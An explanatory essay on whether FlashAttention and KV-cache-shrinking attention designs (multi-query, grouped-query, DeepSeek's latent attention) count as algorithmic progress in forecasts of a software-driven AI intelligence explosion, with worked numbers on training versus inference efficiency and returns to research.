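# Whether attention and inference-efficiency innovations count as algorithmic progress for AI takeoff

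## Training efficiency, running efficiency and the feedback loop

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in software that lets a system do more with the same computing hardware, or the same with less. It plays a large part in forecasts of AI takeoff, the hypothetical period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This is because AI systems could improve software without waiting for new chips or data centres. Over the past several years, engineers have made language models much cheaper to run by changing one component, attention. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that a chip moves less data. Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention shrink the record that a model keeps of the text so far, and other methods compress that record or skip parts of it. These techniques save a great deal of hardware time, but they barely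 change how much a model learns from a given amount of training computation, which is what most estimates of algorithmic progress measure. Whether they count for takeoff depends on the role that efficiency plays in the forecasts.

### How a language model runs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, as Kiely explains in *LLM Inference Mechanics*. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, according to Modular's *How does LLM inference work*, attention mixes information across tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately.

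Attention works with three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value, which the model gets by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of learned weights. To update token *i*, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. This gives one score per token. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions:

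output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The vector for a pronoun can take in information about the noun it refers to in this way. A layer runs several such calculations in parallel, in separate heads with their own parameters (learned weights). Llama 2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers of 40 heads, and each key or value in a head is 128 numbers long.

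Training sets a model's weights. The training program feeds in batches of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, or loss. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the model generates new tokens one at a time. Machine Learning Mastery's *Using a Transformer Model* says this difference changes almost everything about performance.

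Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer token by token, because each token depends on the ones before it. A naive program would reprocess the entire text for every new token, so the feed-forward work to generate *n* tokens would grow with *n*² and the attention work with *n*³. Most of this work is repeated, because a token draws only on earlier tokens and its keys and values stay the same however much text follows. The program can therefore store them in a KV cache. For each new token, the model computes a query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the cached keys (Machine Learning Mastery explains these steps). With the cache, feed-forward work grows with *n* and attention work with *n*².

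The price is memory. An online textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, gives the size of the cache as

2 × bytes per number × head length × key-value heads × layers × tokens

where the 2 covers keys and values. For Llama 2-13B, at two bytes a number, that is about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The weights of the model take 26 gigabytes, so four conversations of that length need more memory than the model itself.

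The cache also limits speed. Google's TPU v5e chip can perform about 240 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Training and prefill keep such a chip busy because it uses each weight it fetches for hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. During decode, however, each conversation has its own cache, and the attention step in a standard transformer does only about one operation per byte of cache it fetches. The arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle, and memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the chip can move each second) limits the speed of decode.

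### Three meanings of efficiency

Efficiency can mean loss per training FLOP, which is how far the loss falls for a given number of arithmetic operations during training. A better architecture or cleaner data improves it, but hardware speed does not affect it.

Another is hardware time per training run, which equals

training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose engineers rewrite the code and utilisation goes from 40% to 50%. The run finishes in four-fifths of the time with the same loss at the end. The developer has saved money, and could spend it on a longer run, but the model has learned no more from each operation.

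Finally there is hardware time per token served. In decode with few simultaneous users, a chip spends its time fetching weights and caches, so the time for one step, in which every user gets one token, is at least

(number of users × cache per user + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model gives a worked example with Llama 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips. With eight users, each with 8,192 tokens of text, a step takes at least 12.1 milliseconds and the chips produce at most 659 tokens a second. If the KV cache were a fifth of the size, the minimum step time would fall to 5.6 milliseconds and the ceiling would rise to 1,429 tokens a second. The smaller cache would also free enough memory for the chips to hold 64 users instead of about 16, and with 64 users the ceiling would be 3,757 tokens a second. Real systems fall short of these theoretical limits, but a smaller cache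 should still increase their output, even though the model's training FLOP are unchanged.

The literature does not always distinguish these. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, but then offers training time as a simple way to measure it. By its estimate, matching the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less time in 2026 than in 2019. Faster code on the same chips would reduce training time without reducing compute, so the time measure includes gains that the definition excludes.

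### Effective compute

Forecasters have mostly built on training compute, through the notion of effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it with a graph in its newsletter Gradient Updates. Training compute runs along the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability up the vertical one. Models built with the same software lie on a rising line: more compute, more capability. A software innovation shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain, and

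effective compute = compute efficiency gain × physical training compute

If new software makes training three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the capability that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old software. A developer can use the gain to train a model of the old quality with a third of the compute, or a better model with the same compute.

In this simplified picture, the old and new lines are parallel, but some innovations help more at larger scale, so their gain has no single value. Distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, also fits the picture badly. It lets the small model reach a known level of capability with much less compute, but it does not let anyone reach a higher level than the large model had.

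A smaller KV cache that leaves the model's quality unchanged doesn't change this graph, because the same training compute still gives the same capability, even if each answer costs a third of what it did. Epoch AI acknowledges that inference software also improves, but sets that progress aside to concentrate on training. This is reasonable for predicting when a given capability will arrive, but less obviously so for predicting what happens after AI systems take over AI research.

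### The software intelligence explosion and r

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a software-driven intelligence explosion as one in which automating AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less through software advances alone. In this feedback loop, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The software advances they list include both more efficient training and more efficient inference. They estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

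The loop might stop because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to weigh this against the growth of the workforce. In the model, a fixed stock of hardware runs equally productive AI researchers, who each write one research paper a month. The papers reduce the compute needed to run each researcher, so the same hardware can run more of them, but they don't make any researcher better at research.

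Suppose the hardware can run one AI researcher at first, each researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, so progress speeds up.

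| Papers needed for successive doublings | Researchers at work | Months for each doubling | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | speeds up |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the number of papers needed grows by less or more than a factor of two each time the workforce doubles. In the bottom row, the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow, so the model gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Eth and Davidson do not take that literally, because physical limits would slow progress at some point, but they see no reason to expect those limits just above human level.

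The returns to software research, *r*, put this into one number: how many times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. If r stays constant, one doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. The workforce doing it is twice as large. Divide one by the other, and each doubling takes

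2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the factor is exactly 1. The slowing row of the table corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating row to about 1.7.

Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle in their terms, but it is still a roughly 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress decelerates when r is below 1, but it can still be very fast for a while.

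The same threshold comes out of a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) use in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Let *A* be software efficiency and *L* the number of researchers, and let A grow at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much extra researchers help at any one time and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The proportional growth rate of A is then L^λ × A^(−β). If AI systems do all the research and their number rises in step with A, this becomes A^(λ−β), which increases over time when λ is larger than β. So r is λ/β and the threshold is again 1.

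This covers only diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues list other frictions that r does not measure, such as the compute needed for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and months-long training runs.

### Which efficiency the loop runs on

That derivation assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in step with A. This is true by construction in the toy model, where A measures how efficiently those researchers run and the feedback comes entirely from reducing the hardware time per token served. Most of the data used to estimate r, however, concern training compute. The central estimates, many of them somewhat above 1, describe how fast the compute needed for training has fallen relative to research effort.

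Eth and Davidson caution that an r above 1 in the image recognition data does not straightforwardly meet the condition for an explosion, because the analysis they rely on tracked training efficiency. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in a footnote, saying that a loop that works by increasing the number of AI researchers involves inference efficiency, while its own estimates cover only training efficiency.

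Ho and Whitfill write the effective number of automated researchers as A^c, where c is a constant. If A stands for training efficiency, c determines how much a gain in training efficiency increases the effective number of researchers. Substituting A^c for L in the growth equation makes the condition for acceleration c × r > 1, which reduces to the familiar r > 1 only when c = 1.

However, c could be smaller. Suppose an innovation lets a model with half as many parameters do the same job. The model then needs half as much compute to run and about a quarter as much to train. Training compute falls further because the smaller model also needs half as much data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that, for a fixed compute budget, developers should scale training data in proportion to model size. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would be the square of running efficiency,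 and c would be one half. An r of 1.5 measured on training would then act like 0.75 in the loop, and progress would fizzle out instead of accelerating. Eth and Davidson raise this case but also give counterexamples. Distillation and quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) mainly make models more efficient to run, as do smaller caches.

Overall they expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, and cite OpenAI's measurements on image recognition, where running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. This is weak evidence for language models, because image classifiers don't generate output token by token and have no KV cache, so the largest inference savings of recent years don't apply to them.

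Training gains can also feed the loop by making automated researchers smarter instead of more numerous. Ho and Whitfill suspect that most people mean this by an intelligence explosion, and remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. In Cunningham and colleagues' main loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Training efficiency is the right quantity for that loop, but modeling the loop also requires an estimate of how much research effort rises with capability, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on this.

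The attention and cache techniques directly lower the cost of running an AI researcher, which is the variable that drives the toy model, but they barely show up in measures of training compute. If r is estimated from data on training efficiency, how much, if anything, should a forecaster add for gains like these?

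## FlashAttention: the same calculation with less memory traffic

FlashAttention is a kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains most language models. It reduces the GPU time needed for both training and inference but leaves the trained model unchanged. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a GPU could compute attention several times faster by moving less data to and from its main memory, even though it did slightly more arithmetic.

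### Why ordinary attention is slow

Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so each head has a table of *n*² scores for a text of *n* tokens. GPT-2 processes 1,024 tokens at a time, and each token's query in a head is 64 numbers long. One head therefore has about 66,000 numbers in its queries and about a million in its table of scores. At 8,192 tokens, the table would have 67 million entries, 128 times as many numbers as the queries for the same text.

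A GPU can't keep a table of this size next to its arithmetic units. NVIDIA's A100, the chip that Dao and colleagues used, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. It also has 108 small processors with 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory each. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast as main memory, but at two bytes a number, one score table for GPT-2 takes up two megabytes.

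An ordinary attention program computes a table of scores and writes it to main memory. It then reads the table back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights to a second table of the same size, and reads those weights back to compute a weighted sum of the values. Softmax needs only a few operations per number, so the chip spends much of this time waiting for data. Earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but many of their methods were no faster in practice because they didn't account for the time spent accessing memory.

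### How FlashAttention avoids the table

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. The chip loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values, computes their scores, uses those scores immediately and then discards them, so it never writes the full table of scores to main memory.

Softmax makes this difficult. The weights for a token must add up to 1, so each weight depends on every score in the row, and the chip has only a few of them at a time. The program gets round this by keeping running totals and correcting them as more scores arrive. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (*m*), a sum of exponentials (*ℓ*) and a weighted sum of values (*o*). When a new block brings scores s_j and values v_j, it updates all three:

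m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′) v_j

After the last block, the output is *o* / *ℓ*. Subtracting the maximum stops the exponentials from overflowing the chip's number format. This doesn't change the result, because it scales *o* and *ℓ* equally.

Suppose a token has four scores, and the chip gets 1 and 3 in one block and 5 and 2 in the next. After the first block, the maximum m is 3 and the sum ℓ is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The next block raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds e⁰ + e⁻³, which gives 1.203. Using all four scores at once gives e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁰ + e⁻³, which is also 1.203. The method is exact, apart from tiny rounding differences.

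Training also has a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each model parameter should change. It needs the attention weights again, and ordinary programs store the whole table for it. FlashAttention stores only the output and the final m and ℓ for each row. It then recomputes the tiles from the queries and keys, which is faster than fetching the table from memory.

Dao and colleagues measured this trade for the attention in GPT-2 medium, counting the forward and backward passes together. Compared with standard attention, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic (75.2 billion FLOP, up from 66.6 billion), but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time fell to less than a fifth, from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

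On long texts, the memory traffic of ordinary attention grows with n², and that of FlashAttention with n²d²/M, where *n* is the length of the text, *d* the length of a query and *M* the size of the on-chip memory. Both are quadratic in *n*, but d² is many times smaller than M on real chips, so FlashAttention moves much less data. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can beat this rate of growth for every size of on-chip memory, so later versions mostly had to find gains other than reduced memory traffic.

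### What it saves

Because the calculation is the same, the trained model is as good as before. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on eight A100s with three programs, and each reached a perplexity of 18.2 (a measure of loss, where lower is better). Training took 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face code, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's more carefully tuned Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as the Hugging Face code and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. The gain was smaller with BERT-large, an older language model that they trained on texts of only 512 tokens. FlashAttention took 17.4 minutes, and the code that held the speed record took 20.0.

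FlashAttention speeds up a whole training run less than it speeds up attention, because the rest of the model takes as long as before. If attention takes 30% of a training step and becomes three times faster, it takes 10% of the old step time while the rest still takes 70%, so the step becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times faster. Even if attention took no time, the step would be only 1.43 times faster. But attention takes up a larger share of the step when texts are longer, so FlashAttention helps more with longer texts.

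Loss per training FLOP doesn't reflect this speedup, and would get slightly worse if the count included the recomputed operations. In the formula for effective compute, the gain counts as physical compute, because the same eight chips complete more of the training run each day. This makes FlashAttention hard to account for in measures of compute-equivalent gain, but a developer who rents chips by the hour would pay 43% less to train GPT-2 small with FlashAttention than with Megatron-LM. The developer could also use the saved time to train on longer texts, which improves the model.

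During inference, FlashAttention helps most with prefill, where an ordinary program would build the same n² table. In decode, the scores for each new token form a single row, and most of the attention traffic comes from fetching the KV cache, which FlashAttention does not shrink. Techniques that shrink the cache work well alongside it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that a model with fewer key and value heads gives FlashAttention less data to move.

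### A new version for each chip

The original kernel reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the kernel's speed on the same chip. An A100 can perform 312 trillion FLOP a second in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so Dao removed some of the slower operations, for instance by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. He also split the work for one head of one text across several processors. The original kernel gave it all to one processor, which left others idle when there were only a few long texts to process.

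FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's next chip, the H100. The H100 has separate units for moving data and multiplying matrices, but FlashAttention-2 made little use of their ability to work at the same time. The chip can also perform 989 trillion FLOP a second in matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the exponentials in softmax can take half as long as the matrix multiplications. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) does much of the softmax work during matrix multiplication, by having one group of threads compute softmax while another multiplies matrices, and then swapping them. This and other changes made the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times faster. An 8-bit version reaches nearly 1,200 trillion FLOP a second, but it is less accurate because 8-bit numbers need coarser rounding.

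FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, the H100's successor. The B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processors computes no more exponentials per clock cycle than the H100's. For a typical tile, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials on other arithmetic units, using a polynomial whose error is smaller than the rounding error of 16-bit numbers. It also skips the correction by e^(m − m′) unless the maximum has risen a lot. Its forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as that of cuDNN 9.13, a version of NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

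| Version | Chip | Peak speed of chip | Speed of kernel | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 312 | about 80–125 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | up to 230 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | up to 740 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | up to 1,613 | up to 71% |

*Speeds are in trillions of FLOP a second, with 16-bit numbers.*

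From FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4, the speed of the best kernel rose sevenfold. The peak speed of the chips rose by about the same factor, so the kernel's share of that peak hardly changed. Engineers had to rewrite the kernel twice to maintain that share.

There may be little left to gain on the B200. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports kernels that were on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 over 24 test cases, although they were 1.5% slower in the forward pass of the type of attention that language models use. In one kernel they profiled, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would make that kernel only 3.7% faster at the same clock speed.

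The newer B300 chip computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the tricks for avoiding them matter less on the B300. Other engineers are moving to lower precision. *FLAMIA* (2026), for example, describes 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training on both chips.

### The ceiling on optimisation

This history fits an argument that Steven Byrnes makes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He groups FlashAttention with quantization and methods of dividing work among chips, as "optimizations" for a particular hardware and training set-up. He argues that there is always more of this work to do because the set-up keeps changing, but that most of it only keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger.

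Byrnes also argues that the gains on any fixed set-up are limited. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a number needs at least one bit, so the usual 16 can be halved only four times. He therefore rejects the idea that optimisation could give a 10-fold gain after two years, 100-fold after four and 1,000-fold after six. He says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, but the limit on utilisation follows from arithmetic.

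The Red Queen point also means that the same gain could be counted twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a developer with 60% utilisation buys more chips, sees utilisation drop to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating, and gets it back to 60% with better code. The developer might record the better code as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a constant 60% has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

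The first version of the post credited optimisation with a gain of up to 20 times. A commenter replied that utilisation in large training runs had varied by less than a factor of two in six years, and gave five figures:

| Training run | Hardware | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
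| MegaScale (2024) | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

These figures are second-hand, and the commenter says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the comment. The figures are also hard to compare because the 2019 run used a single chip, which lost no time communicating with others, while the Llama 4 run had to coordinate 32,000. Dao measured up to 72% with FlashAttention-2, higher than any figure in the list, but he used only eight chips.

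Byrnes accepted the point and revised his post. He expects optimisation to have little visible effect on utilisation from one year to the next, as the hardware changes. On a fixed set-up, he guesses that it could give a factor of 20 over a slapdash first attempt, and perhaps 3 over code that engineers have already worked on for some months. The commenter's figures are relevant to the year-to-year comparison, but they can't show how much a particular kernel contributed, because utilisation might have fallen without it.

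Dao trained models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s, with and without the kernels. The table gives the training speed per chip in trillions of FLOP per second, with the share of the chip's peak in brackets.

| Model and text length | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2,000 tokens | 142 (46%) | 189 (61%) | 196 (63%) |
| 1.3 billion, 8,000 tokens | 72 (23%) | 170 (54%) | 220 (71%) |
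| 2.7 billion, 2,000 tokens | 149 (48%) | 189 (61%) | 205 (66%) |
| 2.7 billion, 8,000 tokens | 80 (26%) | 175 (56%) | 225 (72%) |

FlashAttention-2 made training about 1.4 times faster on 2,000-token texts and about three times faster on 8,000-token texts. Dao's formula counts scores between a token and later tokens, which a language model doesn't need, so the percentages are too high, especially for the longer texts. This doesn't affect the speed-ups, because he used the same formula in every column.

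Without the kernels, utilisation could have been much lower in runs with long texts. But developers would hardly have accepted 23%, and they might have trained on shorter texts, or other engineers might have written similar kernels. Dao credits Phil Tillet, who wrote a version of FlashAttention in the programming language Triton, with first suggesting and implementing some of the changes in FlashAttention-2. So the table probably overstates what would have been lost if Dao and his colleagues had never published, though it is a fair measure of what this kind of engineering is worth.

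Keeping an old kernel on a new chip similarly slows training. Suppose attention is a fifth of the operations in a training step on an H100, and everything else runs at 80% of peak. If FlashAttention-2 runs at 35% of peak, overall utilisation is 1 / (0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.35) = 64%. With FlashAttention-3 at 75%, it is 79%. A developer who doesn't switch loses about a fifth of the speed the new chip could give, before any communication losses.

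In a software intelligence explosion, the limit on gains from faster code matters more than the need to rewrite kernels for each new chip, because developers get no new chips. If a developer's training runs achieve 40% utilisation, perfect code would make them 2.5 times faster, which is 1.3 doublings, and real code would fall short of that. Lower precision could add a few more doublings at most, where the chips support it and the model tolerates it. AI researchers could achieve these valuable gains quickly, but a feedback loop that runs for many doublings would need improvements that change the calculation itself.

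## Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention: storing less for each token

Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention change what a model calculates so that it stores fewer numbers for each token. This shrinks the KV cache, whereas FlashAttention leaves both the calculation and the cache size unchanged. A developer has to build these methods into a model during training or retrofit them afterwards. They may make the model slightly better or worse, but they can make decoding several times faster.

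### The size of the cache

The KV cache grows in proportion to the number of key-value heads, the sets of keys and values that each layer stores. The original transformer uses multi-head attention, in which every attention head has its own keys and values. In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads of dimension 128 (the length of one key or value) and two bytes per number, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes, per token. The table compares this with the other designs, for one token and for a text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

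| Design | Numbers stored per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 64 key-value heads | 16,384 | 2.6 MB | 344 GB | 103 ms |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 328 KB | 43 GB | 12.8 ms |
| Latent, 576 numbers | 576 | 92 KB | 12 GB | 3.6 ms |
| Multi-query, 1 key-value head | 256 | 41 KB | 5.4 GB | 1.6 ms |

*Reading times assume the full bandwidth of one NVIDIA H100, 3.35 terabytes a second.*

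An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With multi-head attention, the cache for one conversation of this length would fill more than four H100s, and the chips would have to read all of it again for every new token. Eight key-value heads is realistic for a model of this size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure of 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba.

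### One set of keys and values for all heads

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, the most drastic of these savings. Each head has its own queries, so different heads can still weight tokens differently, but all heads share one set of keys and values.

His analysis of decode explains why this should help. For each arithmetic operation, a chip that runs multi-head attention makes a number of memory accesses proportional to

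n/d + 1/b

where *n* is the number of tokens in the text, *d* the length of a token's vector and *b* the number of texts that the chip handles at once. The 1/b comes from the model's weights and shrinks when the chip handles more texts together. The n/d comes from the cache and does not, because each text has its own. If *h* heads share one set of keys and values, this term falls to n/(dh).

Shazeer tested the idea on translation models with eight heads and 211 million parameters. Sharing removes some weights from the attention layers, so he widened the feed-forward networks to keep the total number of parameters the same. Decoding became 12 times faster, with one step for 1,024 texts taking 3.9 milliseconds instead of 47. A training step took 425 milliseconds instead of 433.

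The quality of the translations hardly changed. On one test set, the multi-query model scored 28.5 and the original 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On other comparisons, the multi-query model was about 0.2 points behind. In a separate language-modeling experiment, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Shazeer also tried to shrink the cache by using fewer heads or shorter keys and values, but those models did worse than the multi-query model, with perplexities between 30.9 and 31.2.

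Estimates of algorithmic progress based on training would count this as a slight step backwards, because the same training run gives a model with about 1% higher perplexity. Yet the model produces text 12 times faster on the same chips. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) says that sharing heads lowers quality because it removes parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since Shazeer's multi-query models had as many parameters as the originals.

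### Sharing within groups

Multi-query attention causes more trouble in larger models. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several versions of T5 Large, a Google model that reads one text and writes another, with multi-query attention from the start. The loss repeatedly spiked during training, and the models broke down when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Larger models also tend to have more heads, so sharing a single set of keys and values reduces what they store by a larger factor. They need this reduction less, because the cache grows with the width of the model while the weights grow with the square of the width.

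Ainslie and his colleagues therefore divided the heads into groups and gave each group its own keys and values. This is equivalent to multi-query attention when there is only one group, and to multi-head attention when every head has its own group. They chose eight groups because going from one to eight slowed the model only modestly, while adding more slowed it increasingly.

They also showed how to convert an already trained model. They averaged the matrices that produce keys and values across the heads in each group, then trained the model for another 5% of its original training steps so that it could adapt. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting with random ones. Training beyond 5% brought diminishing returns. They applied the method to T5 XXL, the largest T5 model, and averaged the results over seven tasks in summarisation, translation and question answering.

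| Model | Attention | Seconds per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large | multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5 XXL | multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL | multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5 XXL | grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |

With eight groups, T5 XXL ran 5.4 times as fast and lost 0.1 points. It was also faster than T5 Large, which scored 1.1 points lower. A developer with a fixed budget for running a model could therefore have switched to a larger and better one. In this way, running models more efficiently can increase capability without changing what the model learns per training FLOP.

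Ainslie and his colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Five of the seven tasks are summarisation, which they scored by word overlap with a reference summary, a flawed measure. They did not train a grouped-query XXL model from scratch for comparison. Unlike most current language models, T5 has a separate encoder for its input, and they expected grouped-query attention to have a larger advantage over multi-query attention in models without one.

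Grouped-query attention also suits models that run on several chips. Engineers often split a layer's heads across chips, and each chip then needs the keys and values that its heads use. If the 80-layer model runs on eight chips with multi-query attention, each chip must hold a copy of the single shared set, which takes 41 kilobytes per token. With eight groups, each chip holds the keys and values of one group, which also take 41 kilobytes per token, so the grouped-query model, which is the better one, needs no more memory than the multi-query model.

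### Compressing keys and values together

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced multi-head latent attention with its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024. The heads don't share keys and values. The model stores one short vector per token in each layer, and each head has its own matrices for turning that vector into a key and a value. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations for the next model, which uses the same design. From a token's vector *h*, the layer computes a latent vector *c*, and from that the key and value for head *i*:

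c = W_down h

k_i = W_i^K c

v_i = W_i^V c

The model learns these matrices during training along with its other weights, so it learns a compression that preserves the information its heads use. In DeepSeek-V3, *c* has 512 numbers. Many language models represent word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on a token's position. Rotating the rebuilt keys would interfere with the shortcut described below, so DeepSeek put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers that all the heads share. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, a little more than twice as many as multi-query attention with heads of dimension 128.

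A simple program would read all the latent vectors at each decode step and rebuild the keys and values of every earlier token. This would waste most of the benefit, because it would repeat the same multiplications for every new token. But the score between a query and a stored token, leaving position aside, is

q_i · (W_i^K c_j) = (W_i^Kᵀ q_i) · c_j

The program can therefore multiply the new token's query by the matrix once, and compare the result directly with the stored latent vectors. With 131,072 tokens in the cache, one multiplication by the matrix replaces 131,072 of them. The values work similarly:

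Σ_j w_ij W_i^V c_j = W_i^V Σ_j w_ij c_j

so the program sums the latent vectors first and applies the matrix once at the end. Engineers say that the query and output steps "absorb" the two matrices. The result is the same apart from rounding, and the full keys and values never exist during decode.

The program could also combine W_i^K in advance with the matrix that produces the query. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, point out that this increases memory traffic. For one head of DeepSeek-V3, combining the two matrices raises the total number of entries from 262,144 to 786,432, so the chip would have to fetch three times as many weights.

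Absorption increases the arithmetic. Each query is compared with a stored vector of 576 numbers instead of a key of 192 (128 for content and 64 for position), and the weighted sum runs over vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. Each head therefore does 1,088 multiplications per stored token instead of 320, or 3.4 times as many. But the chip reads a much smaller cache, and it uses each latent vector for all 128 heads, as both key and value.

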